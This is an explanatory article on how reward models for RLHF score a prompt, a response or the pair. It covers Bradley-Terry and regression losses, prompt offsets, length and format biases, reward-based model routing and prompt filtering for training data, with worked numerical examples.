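# Scoring the prompt, the response or the pair: what a reward model learns from each

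## What does a reward model read when it gives a score?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives text a numerical score, with higher scores meant for better text. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chat assistants. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of a human judge, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several answers or choose which examples to keep in a training set.

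The text a reward model scores usually has two parts. The prompt, written x, is the request or conversation that a language model is answering. The response, written y, is the text the language model produces. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), x is "What is the capital of France?" and y is "Paris". *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a reward model as something that evaluates an output given an input, so the standard design reads both parts. A builder can also withhold one part, and a reward model that receives both may use only one.

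Reward models learn from human or AI judgements, most commonly comparisons. About 40 contractors supplied the labels for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chat-style model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a labeler ranked between four and nine responses to one prompt, and ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so a reward model trained on such rankings learns from noisy data.

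Ratings are the other common format. An annotator scores one response at a time, say from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same prompts and responses. Their annotators first rated each response on five qualities, then said which of the two was better and by how much, on a scale from "slightly" to "much". The formats overlap heavily but are not interchangeable. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Annotators saw the prompt in both formats, so the labels contain information about how well the response suits the request, whether or not a model trained on them learns it.

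### From a sequence of words to one number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Normally, a final layer uses the hidden state to predict the next token. To make a reward model, a builder replaces this layer with a much smaller one called the scoring head.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the default recipe. The builder joins prompt and response into one sequence, runs the language model over all of it, takes the hidden state at the last real token (skipping any padding) and passes it through a linear layer with a single output:

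r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token and w is a list of learned weights of the same length. The model also computes an output at every earlier token, but the standard recipe discards those, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. Some builders train the whole network and others train only the head. For its reward model, *OR Else* (2026) freezes a small Llama model and trains a head with one hidden layer and about a million parameters on 8,000 preference pairs.

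These models compute the score from the last token's hidden state because they process text from left to right. The hidden state at any position can depend only on the tokens up to that position, so only the state at the end of the response can reflect both the full prompt and the full response. Both affect the score through the same vector, and the resulting single number doesn't show how much each contributed. The architecture lets the model use the prompt, but whether the score actually changes with the prompt depends on what the model learned in training.

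Besides these scalar models, *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists generative reward models, which use the language model itself to discriminate between responses, and models that yield an implicit reward after direct training on preferences. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses, needs no trained head, but its builder still has to choose what text to give it.

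### Two ways to train the score

For comparisons, the usual starting point is a model of paired contests that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, turns this into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

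L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

with y⁺ the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected.

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.4 and the rejected one 1.5. The gap is 0.9, so the model's implied probability of the human choice is σ(0.9) = 0.711, and the loss is 0.341. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss log 2, about 0.693. If they were swapped, the loss would be 1.241. A gap of 3 lowers the loss to 0.049, and widening the gap further reduces it very little.

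The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.4 and 101.5 give the same loss of 0.341, because any amount added to both scores cancels. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team had to set it by shifting the scores so that the answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

For ratings, the usual choice is squared error. If h is the human rating of a response, the pointwise regression loss is

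L = ( r(x, y) − h )²

If the annotator rated the responses 3 and 1, the same two scores would have errors of −0.6 and 0.5. The squared errors would be 0.36 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.305. Adding 100 to both scores would now greatly increase the mean squared error, because each score has to be close to its own rating.

Wang and colleagues compared regression and Bradley-Terry losses on matched data, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a model picks the better of two responses to one prompt. Regression on helpfulness reached 93.0 percent and the plain Bradley-Terry loss 91.5. A version of Bradley-Terry that gives more weight to strong preferences reached 92.7, or 93.7 when applied to a model already trained with regression. These differences are small, so the choice of loss seems to matter little on this kind of test, but RewardBench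 doesn't compare responses to different prompts.

### Three scoring targets and three parts of a score

A scoring target is the text that a scorer reads and rates, and there are three of them. A prompt-only scorer computes s(x) and can register, for instance, that a request is vague or difficult. A response-only scorer computes s(y) and can register length, fluency, formatting or a rude tone. A pair scorer computes s(x, y). ("Pair" here means a prompt with its response. A preference pair is something else, two responses to the same prompt.)

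What a scorer can represent depends on whether it scores the prompt, the response or the pair. A response-only scorer s(y) cannot rate "Paris" as a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another, however much data it is trained on, because it returns the same value both times. A pair scorer is more general and includes the prompt-only and response-only scorers as special cases. If its output never changes with the prompt x, it is in practice a response-only scorer with a longer input.

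To talk about these cases it helps to write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = c(x) + q(y) + m(x, y)

The term c(x) is the prompt offset, the same for every response to a given prompt. The term q(y) is the response-only signal, which stays with a response wherever it goes. The match signal m(x, y) depends on how well this response answers this prompt. For two responses to one prompt, the difference in scores is

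r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [ q(y₁) − q(y₂) ] + [ m(x, y₁) − m(x, y₂) ]

so a correct ranking can come from the response-only signal, from the match signal or from a mixture. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, use a similar sum with two terms, a "prompt-free" reward and a "prompt-related" one.

The three-part split is a way of thinking about a score, but it can't be recovered from a trained model because the same scores can be split in infinitely many ways. Subtracting any function f(y) from q and adding it to m leaves every score unchanged but changes how much of the score is attributed to each part. For example, f(y) could be one point for every response over 100 words. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this problem with four sets of effects for two yes/no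 variables. The sets seem to contradict each other about how the variables interact, yet all four produce identical outputs.

Their remedy is to require that the parts average to zero. Here, q must average to zero over responses, and m must average to zero over the responses to each prompt and over the prompts for each response. Any overall average goes into c. Except in degenerate cases, only one split meets these conditions. But the averages are weighted by how often each kind of prompt and response occurs, so the split depends on the choice of data. Lengerich and colleagues accept this and argue that effects have meaning only together with a data distribution. Mao and colleagues add different conditions to determine their two terms, and concede that a simple sum may not suit every reward model.

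### Ten prompts, two answers each

A made-up dataset has ten prompts. Eight ask for a detailed explanation and two for a one-sentence answer. Each prompt comes with a long answer and a short one, equally accurate. Annotators prefer whichever length the prompt asked for, so the long answer wins eight times and the short answer twice.

A pair scorer can rank all ten correctly if it detects which length the prompt asks for and gives the higher score to the answer that complies. A response-only scorer with the rule "longer wins" gets eight. A prompt-only scorer gives both answers to each prompt the same score, so it ties on all ten. It gets five on average if a coin flip breaks the ties, and none if ties count as errors, as they do in the accuracy figures in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026).

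If the mix were five detailed requests and five brief ones, with answers as good or bad as before, the pair scorer would still get all ten right and the prompt-only scorer would still tie. The "longer wins" rule would drop to five, which is chance. With two detailed requests and eight brief ones, it would get two, well below chance.

The training loss follows the same pattern. If the length rule scores the long answer g points higher, and the long answer wins eight of ten comparisons, the average Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when σ(g) = 0.8, or g = 1.39, where it equals 0.500.

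| Scorer | Correct, 8 and 2 | Correct, 5 and 5 | Lowest loss, 8 and 2 | Lowest loss, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, using the requested length | 10 | 10 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |
| Response-only, "longer wins" | 8 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Prompt-only | ties on all 10 | ties on all 10 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

On the original mix, then, a model can reduce its loss from 0.693 to 0.500 without using any of the prompt. The training curve would show improvement, but the model would be learning something other than what the annotators were responding to.

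The example also shows how the split of a score depends on the data. A perfect pair scorer gives 1 to an answer of the requested length and 0 to an answer of the other length. If we treat all long answers as alike and all short answers as alike, the zero-average conditions produce the following parts.

| Part of the score | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| c, every prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| q, long answer | +0.3 | 0 |
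| q, short answer | −0.3 | 0 |
| m, detail requested, long answer | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| m, detail requested, short answer | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| m, one sentence requested, long answer | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| m, one sentence requested, short answer | +0.8 | +0.5 |

The scorer is the same function in both columns, and each column adds up to the same ones and zeros. On the first mix, a response-only signal favouring length accounts for 36 percent of the variance in its scores, while on the second there is no response-only signal. A nonzero q therefore doesn't prove that a scorer has gone wrong, since it may only reflect that long answers usually suit the prompts in that dataset.

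Mao and colleagues assembled pairs from a public collection of preferences so that the longer response won 80 percent of the time, then trained a small Llama on them as a reward model. During training, the model quickly developed a preference for length, at the expense of the pairs in which the shorter response had won. It averaged 50.6 percent on RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50, and only 29.8 percent in the category of difficult chat comparisons. Length bias probably does not explain all of this, because the same small model reached only 55.8 percent when they trained it on the same data with a correction for the bias.

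An accuracy of eight out of ten might raise suspicion, but ten out of ten can mislead too. In most preference datasets, each response appears under a single prompt, and Mao and colleagues observe that the loss falls as long as the gap between the two scores in each pair grows, even if the model ignores prompts. In the made-up dataset, a response-only scorer with enough capacity could memorize which ten of the twenty answers won and make no mistakes. Testing it on new prompts would reveal the memorization, but if those prompts came in the same eight-to-two mix, a scorer that relied on length would still get about 80 percent right.

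Accuracy on a dataset does not show which part of the text a scorer read. Finding out requires holding the response fixed and changing or removing the prompt. Such tests on trained models have given mixed results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the match between a response and its own prompt had 4 to 18 times the effect of the response itself, but *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the question from a reasoning problem changed the scores relatively little.

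## What can a scorer learn from the prompt alone?

A prompt-only scorer gives the same number to every response to a prompt, so its entire output is a prompt offset, c(x). Whether it can learn anything useful depends on the labels. A preference between two responses to one prompt contains no information about the offset. Ratings and records of how well particular language models handled a prompt often do.

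### Why preferences leave the offset free

Take any reward model r(x, y) and add a function of the prompt to it, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [ r(x, y₁) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y₂) + c(x) ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so it stays the same for every pair. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the difference has the right sign, doesn't change either. The best-of-n choice, the highest-scoring of n responses to one prompt, also stays the same because the differences between their scores don't change. All of this holds for any c, even if it is very large or takes unrelated values for different prompts.

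Here is a made-up case with two prompts, three responses to each, and offsets of −3 for prompt A and +5 for prompt B.

| Response | Original score | Score with offset |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| A2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| A3 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| B1 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| B3 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Suppose annotators agree with the model's order within each prompt, except that they prefer B2 to B1. In both columns, the model gets five of the six within-prompt pairs right, its loss is 0.341 on the preference for A1 over A2 and 1.171 on the preference for B2 over B1, and best-of-3 picks A1 and B1. Only the comparison between prompts changes. A1 scores 1.4 points above B1 in the first column and 6.6 points below it in the second, which matters to a developer who selects training data from many prompts at once.

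The same cancellation stops a prompt-only scorer from learning. For a pair with score gap g, training on the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down, each with a gradient of size 1 − σ(g). A prompt-only scorer gives both responses the same score, so the two gradients cancel, which is why its loss could not fall below 0.693 in the ten-prompt example.

A reward model that reads both the prompt and the response will still have some offset for each prompt. The preference loss doesn't determine this offset, so it is a by-product of the pretrained network and of weight updates that reduced the loss by changing the gaps between scores.

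### Why ratings determine it

Regression on ratings works differently. Suppose a prompt has n responses with scores r_j and human ratings h_j, and let e_j = r_j − h_j be the errors, with mean ē. Writing each error as ē + (e_j − ē), squaring and averaging gives

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē²

because the deviations from the mean sum to zero, which removes the cross term. Since ē is the mean score minus the mean rating, the loss splits into

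L = L_W + L_B, with L_W = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² and L_B = (r̄ − h̄)²

L_W is the error in the differences within the prompt, and L_B is the squared error in the prompt's mean. An offset changes only L_B. In the earlier example, with ratings of 3 and 1 and errors of −0.6 and 0.5, L_W is 0.3025 and L_B is 0.0025. Adding 100 to both scores raises L_B to about 9,990. The best offset is +0.05, which raises the mean score to the mean rating of 2.

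A prompt-only scorer can therefore learn from ratings. Its best output is the average rating that responses to such a prompt receive. Here it would output 2 for both responses and have a loss of 1, all of it due to the difference between the responses, which the scorer cannot represent. The average rating also depends on who or what wrote the responses, and a stronger language model would presumably have raised it.

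How much a scorer can learn from the prompt alone varies a lot between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated what share of the variation in human helpfulness ratings lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share was about 24 percent in HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses, and about 2 percent in its successor HelpSteer2, where the interval included zero. The datasets differ in their raters, rating procedure and source of responses, so it is hard to say which difference caused the drop. Whatever the cause, a prompt-only scorer trained on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings would have almost nothing to predict.

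It is unclear whether learning the offset helps or hurts a model's ranking of responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models with the full loss and with L_B removed. On groups of four HelpSteer responses, removing L_B slightly improved within-prompt accuracy, from 75.3 to 76.1 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On HelpSteer2 pairs, the full loss did better, with 68.1 percent against 65.0 percent without L_B.

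Labels can also describe the prompt itself, as when annotators mark a request as harmful. A prompt-only scorer trained on such labels is an ordinary classifier.

### Does the offset matter in reinforcement learning?

In RLHF, the usual goal is a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. The language model under training, called the policy π, maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

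where π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. Adding c(x) to the reward raises J by the average of c(x) over the prompts. The policy has no influence on which prompts it gets, so this is the same constant for every policy and cannot change which one is best.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as a result about equivalent rewards. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. That policy has a known formula:

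π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. An offset multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the probabilities stay the same. For example, if β is 0.5 and the starting model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, scores of 2.4 and 1.5 lead the optimal policy to choose the higher-scoring response with probability 0.858. With scores of 102.4 and 101.5, the probability is still 0.858.

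DPO trains the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and treats β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the reward. In the example, the two responses have implicit rewards of 0.27 and −0.63. The gap is still 0.9, but the offset is now fixed because probabilities must sum to one, and any c(x) in the original reward has disappeared.

The offset can still make the optimum harder to reach, because it adds noise to the gradient estimates. Algorithms estimate the direction of improvement from sampled responses, weighting each sample by its reward. For example, a policy might choose between the two responses with equal probability and have one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of the first. Ignoring the KL term, the gradient estimate from a single sample is half the reward if the policy picks the first response and minus half the reward if it picks the second. With scores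 of 2.4 and 1.5, the estimate is either 1.2 or −0.75, with a mean of 0.225. With 100 added to both scores, it is either 51.2 or −50.75. The mean is still 0.225, but the standard deviation rises from about 1 to about 51.

Rafailov and colleagues note that leaving out the normalizing term can give the policy gradient high variance and make learning unstable. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline for each prompt. The baseline can be a learned estimate of the prompt's value, which may be hard to train, or the score of a human-written answer. The popular algorithm GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels c(x) exactly.

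### When the offset attaches to a format

So far the offset has depended only on the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the offset trained reward models learn also depends on features that responses to the prompt share. Responses to a given kind of prompt tend to look alike. If every request for an academic paper comes with academic papers, the model may learn a bias towards the combination of that prompt and that format. They write this bias as C(x, ȳ), where ȳ is the average response to the prompt and carries the shared features.

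The preference loss can't correct such a bias while all the responses to a prompt share the format. The bias is then the same for both members of each pair, and the cancellation works as before. It stops working when a response has the right subject in the wrong format. Suppose x_b asks for a brief on theme b, y_b is such a brief, and y_ab is an academic paper on theme b. If the two are about equally good apart from the bias, the paper wins whenever

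C(x_b, ȳ_a) > C(x_b, ȳ_b)

where ȳ_a is the typical academic paper and ȳ_b the typical brief. A policy that stumbles on this during reinforcement learning would start writing academic papers for people who asked for briefs.

Wang and colleagues say the inequality is highly likely if the model has learned a much larger bias for academic papers under their own prompts than for briefs under theirs. This argument has a gap, because the larger bias could belong to the request for a paper. It would then be a harmless c(x) that no longer applies when the prompt changes. The bias causes harm only if it is part of the response-only signal q(y), and so applies to the format whatever the prompt. The two cases look the same in training data where prompts and formats always go together. Finding out which one a model learns requires showing it formats that don't match the request.

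Their remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a second linear head to the reward model. This bias head reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, not of the response. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = L_BT + η · [ ( r(x, y⁺) − C )² + ( r(x, y⁻) − C )² ]

C is the bias head's output, and η is 0.05. The penalty pushes C towards the mean score of the prompt's responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives r(x, y) − C as its reward.

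Although the bias is written as C(x, ȳ), the head can compute only a function of the prompt, because the hidden state it reads comes before the response and contains nothing about it. By the proof above, subtracting C can't reorder the answers to a prompt. Any reordering has to come from the penalty's effect on r during training.

Their main example shows this. The prompt asks for a simply worded advertising phrase about healthy eating, and GPT-4 wrote responses on that theme in five formats. The scores are as follows.

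| Format of response | Ordinary reward model | With calibration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech article | −3.01 | −5.76 | −2.75 |
| Advertisement | −3.15 | −4.19 | −1.04 |
| Personal insight | −7.50 | −6.83 | +0.67 |
| Record of a day's meals | −7.88 | −6.52 | +1.36 |
| Poetry | −8.50 | −5.92 | +2.58 |

The ordinary model ranks the tech article just above the advertisement the user asked for, and the calibrated model reverses them. If calibration had only subtracted one number for the prompt from every score, every entry in the last column would be the same. The range of scores also fell from 5.49 to 2.64 in the retrained model.

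The calibration penalty would tend to discourage all large gaps between the two scores in a pair, including justified ones. If C is the mean of the two scores, the penalty equals η times half the squared gap. With η at 0.05, the total loss on the pair is lowest at a gap of about 2.1, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss alone keeps falling as the gap widens.

The reversal is weak evidence because the original gap between the tech article and the advertisement was only 0.14, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.535, close to a coin flip. Retraining can reverse such near-ties even without calibration. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained reward models with the same settings, 15 to 19 percent of within-prompt pairs changed order. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a request for a journal entry about the night sky, the ordinary model ranked the tech article last of five,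 so its bias toward tech articles is not strong.

The broader claim that formats differ in their typical scores has better support. On a purpose-built dataset of 50,000 matched prompt-response pairs in 20 format categories, the ordinary model gave tech articles far higher scores than other categories, and calibration narrowed the differences. This result doesn't show how often such differences in score make a model choose the wrong format.

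Calibration also has clear drawbacks. On a reward-model benchmark, it reduced accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.7 to 74.0 percent and on difficult ones from 41.9 to 34.4, though it raised accuracy on safety and reasoning by about three points each. Training language models with the calibrated rewards raised their score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 29.5 to 31.6, but lowered their average on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrects for length scored 3.67 on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the added constraint lowers the reward model's accuracy and that they have no proof the model will order off-format responses correctly.

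### Predicting a score before there is a response

Since preferences leave the offset free, there is no guarantee that a reward model's average score for a prompt is predictable from the prompt. In practice it often is. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, define the expected reward of a language model π on a prompt as

ER_π(x) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y sampled from π

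and try to predict it without sampling anything from π at the time of use. They took 4,000 prompts, divided equally among chat, instruction following, math and coding, and sampled 32 responses to each from five Llama and Gemma models. Three reward models, all trained with the Bradley-Terry objective, scored the responses. For each language model and reward model, the researchers then fitted a linear model from an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content, to the average score. They used half the prompts for fitting and the other half for testing.

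R² is the share of variance in the true averages that the predictions account for. An R² of zero is no better than guessing the overall mean every time, and a negative R² is worse. Depending on the language model, R² was 0.46 to 0.59 for OpenAssistant's reward model, 0.29 to 0.45 for GRM-2B and 0.22 to 0.44 for InternLM's. Some of this accuracy comes from telling the four prompt categories apart. Within instruction-following prompts, R² for InternLM's model ranged from −0.14 to 0.06, although for OpenAssistant's it stayed positive in every category.

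Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they label speculation. Preference datasets have many prompts and few responses to each, which may lead a model to use one scale for all prompts. And some responses, such as refusals, may score badly whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point.

We can't tell from a good R² whether the predictor has learned the reward model's offset or the quality of the answers. In the notation used earlier, ER_π(x) is c(x) plus the average of q(y) + m(x, y) over the language model's responses, and both parts can vary predictably with the prompt. If we compare two language models on the same prompt, c(x) cancels, so the difference between their expected rewards depends only on their responses. Model routing, which sends each prompt to the language model best suited to it, depends on this difference.

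Their router has one linear predictor per language model. It picks the model with the highest predicted reward minus λ times its cost, where cost is proportional to the number of parameters. Across a range of λ, it offered a better trade-off between reward and cost than sending every prompt to one model. It also beat a control that kept the router's mix of models but shuffled which prompts each one received, so the predictions contain information about which model suits which prompt. With two of the three reward models, it beat a router that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. Adding a language model to the pool requires only one more predictor, while a router trained on head-to-head results needs comparisons with every model already in the pool.

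An average score can mislead if a language model usually answers badly but occasionally brilliantly. Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove that the model with the higher average is likely to win when scores don't spread too widely around the average. The reward models that trained the router also graded it, which might inflate its results, but routing also worked on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions where the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

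Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got lower figures on HelpSteer2. Their linear probes, also built on prompt embeddings, explained 7 to 31 percent of the variance in per-prompt mean reward for six reward models. These figures are cross-validated, so each prediction is for a prompt the probe was not fitted on. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, testing the probes on their own training prompts gave 38 to 53 percent, which shows that such probes can easily overfit. Prompt length and the number of conversation turns explained between 1 and 24 percent. The probe figures may be lower than the routing results simply because an average over HelpSteer2's two responses is much noisier than one over 32.

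They also tried to observe the offset more directly by giving every prompt the same polite but empty reply. If a model's average score for a prompt came mostly from c(x), the fixed reply's score should rise and fall with that average. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40 for the Tulu-3 reward model and −0.01 for ArmoRM. Neither is high, so the average seems to depend heavily on the responses each prompt receives.

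### From a prompt to a ranking of models

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns from human votes instead of using a reward model. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. The site's main leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley-Terry score averaged over everyone's prompts, which is a poor guide to specialized uses. Database queries in SQL make up only 0.6 percent of the prompts, so a stable SQL ranking would require about a million votes across all prompts.

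Their network reads a prompt z and outputs one coefficient for each of 130 language models. The predicted probability that model B beats model A is

P( B beats A | z ) = σ( θ_B(z) − θ_A(z) )

The network never sees a response, but it can learn from preferences because each vote names the two competing models and the network has a separate output for each. A vote for B over A raises B's output and lowers A's. In a prompt-only scorer with a single output, the increase and decrease would cancel, so it can't learn from preferences.

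Frick and colleagues trained networks on up to 1.5 million votes. On 41,507 held-out comparisons, the networks' predictions improved on the average leaderboard by several times as much as that leaderboard improved on a coin flip. In January 2025, the researchers put a router on Chatbot Arena that sent each prompt to the model with the highest coefficient. It took first place with a score of 1389, against 1364 for the best single model available to it. The largest network wasn't the best router overall, though Frick and colleagues said the 1.5-billion-parameter version's unusual result was within statistical error.

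An offset remains even here. Adding the same amount to all 130 coefficients for a prompt changes no predicted win, so the ranking can't show whether the models are all good at a task or all bad. Chatbot Arena lets visitors vote that both answers are bad, and Frick and colleagues use these votes to fix the level. They add an imaginary bad model with a coefficient of zero and set

P( both bad ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(β_A) + exp(β_B) )

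where β_A and β_B are the two models' coefficients in this version. If both are 2, the probability of a "both bad" vote is 0.06. If both are −1, it is 0.58. Subtracting 3 from every coefficient would leave the order of the models intact but predict far more complaints, so the votes now contain evidence about the offset. Ratings supply the same kind of evidence for a reward model.

### Choosing prompts for training

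Developers also score prompts to decide which ones to train on, sometimes by having a language model grade them. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, use a rubric with seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, each graded from 1 to 5. They sorted 1,500 prompts into three groups by average grade, generated several responses to each prompt with a small Llama model, and scored the responses with a reward model. Highly graded prompts had higher-scoring best and worst responses than poorly graded ones. A grade based on the prompt alone therefore predicts something about the responses, although the difference between the groups also includes any offset the reward model gives each group regardless of response quality.

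Developers usually measure a prompt's difficulty by having a model attempt it. For math and other tasks with checkable answers, they sample several solutions and count how many are right. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes removing prompts that are too easy or too hard as a common practice, typically done once before training. *S²R* (2025) reports the most stable results from keeping prompts that the model solves between 10 and 70 percent of the time.

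In GRPO, if all the sampled solutions to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group mean and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. With eight samples per group, a model that solves a problem 95 percent of the time will get all eight right in about 66 percent of groups. At a 50 percent success rate, fewer than 1 percent of groups are all right or all wrong. *MM-Eureka* (2025) filters out such prompts throughout training. In runs without the filter, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed almost to zero.

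Preference training seems to favour different prompts from math training. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses per prompt from different language models, had another model score each response from 0 to 9, and grouped prompts by the variance of the scores. DPO worked best on the low-variance prompts, with the largest advantages on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (3.7 points) and Arena-Hard (4.6). These prompts also did better than ones selected by InsTag, which uses a language model to tag the prompt itself. He and colleagues think that small, consistent differences between responses help the model learn finer distinctions. The result is compatible with the practice in math training, because DPO can learn from two good answers of slightly different quality, while GRPO learns nothing from a group of equally correct ones.

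The best-known method of this kind for chat data is Rejecting Instruction Preferences. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume that poor prompts produce low-quality responses that vary widely. The method samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and selects a chosen and a rejected response. It discards the prompt if the rejected response is too poor or the gap between their scores is too large. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives one set of thresholds: the rejected response must have a length of at least 1,878 and a reward of at least −1, and the gap must be no more than 1. The length rule exists because unclear prompts tend to get short answers, and the gap rule because a wide gap often means that the prompt allows several interpretations.

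Both R.I.P. and a prompt-only scorer lead to a decision about a prompt, but a prompt-only scorer needs just the text of the request, while R.I.P. measures how a particular language model answered it and how a particular reward model scored the answers. A clear but hard prompt can therefore fail when a weak language model writes the responses and pass when a stronger one does.

The reward model's offset also affects whether a prompt passes. Suppose a prompt passes all three tests, with scores of 0.2 for its chosen response and −0.6 for its rejected one. An offset of −1 changes the scores to −0.8 and −1.6. The length and the gap stay the same, but the rejected response now falls below the threshold, so the prompt fails. A reward model trained only on preferences could have either offset with the same training loss.

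In Yu and colleagues' experiments, filtering with R.I.P. improved Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct by 9.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.7 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with unfiltered data, and raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 67.5 to 82.9 on Arena-Hard. These gains don't seem to carry over to every dataset. When Lee and colleagues used R.I.P. as a baseline on 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the resulting model won 8.6 percent of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 11.9 percent with no filtering.

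A simpler reward-based filter also did worse than no filtering, at 9.0 percent, so losing data may have hurt more than the remaining prompts helped. Lee and colleagues got 18.8 percent by keeping every prompt and rewriting the weak ones. They too used the responses to find weak prompts, checking whether the worse of two answers scored below a threshold, and used the rubric to tell a language model what to fix. Human reviewers judged that 88.4 percent of the rewritten prompts kept the original intent, so about one in nine may have become a different task.

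## What can a scorer learn from the response alone?

Unlike a prompt-only scorer, a response-only scorer can give the two responses in a preference pair different scores. It can therefore lower the Bradley-Terry loss by learning any feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones, whether or not that feature relates to the prompt.

Suppose the score is a weight w times a feature f(y), such as length. If d = f(y⁺) − f(y⁻), the loss on a pair is −log σ(w·d), and the slope of the average loss at w = 0 is

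dL/dw = −½ · E[d]

Training therefore starts to put weight on any feature whose average differs between preferred and rejected responses. In the ten-prompt example, if f is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, d is +1 eight times and −1 twice, for an average of 0.6. Training raises w to 1.39, the best gap for the "longer wins" rule.

A scorer that also reads the prompt can learn the same feature, and it then has less pressure to learn anything else. The size of a pair's gradient falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.047 once length, or anything else, has opened a score gap of 3. The gradient stays large for pairs that the feature ranks wrongly. When the length rule has reached its best gap, the gradient is 0.2 for each of the eight prompts that ask for detail and 0.8 for each of the two that ask for one sentence. Those two prompts are a fifth of the data but supply half of the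 remaining gradient towards the match signal. Without them, a model could keep lowering its loss using length alone.

### General quality and surface features

A response-only scorer can learn to recognize qualities that make a response better for most prompts, such as factual accuracy, fluency and internal consistency. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One answer opens by stating that 9.9 is greater, the other that 9.11 is. A scorer that has learned some arithmetic can prefer the first answer without seeing the question, because the second states a falsehood. There are exceptions, such as when a teacher asks for a deliberately wrong answer to use in a quiz.

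A surface feature predicts the label but isn't what makes the answer good. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by calling a feature spurious if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other measured features are held fixed. Putting a whole answer in bold is usually spurious in this sense.

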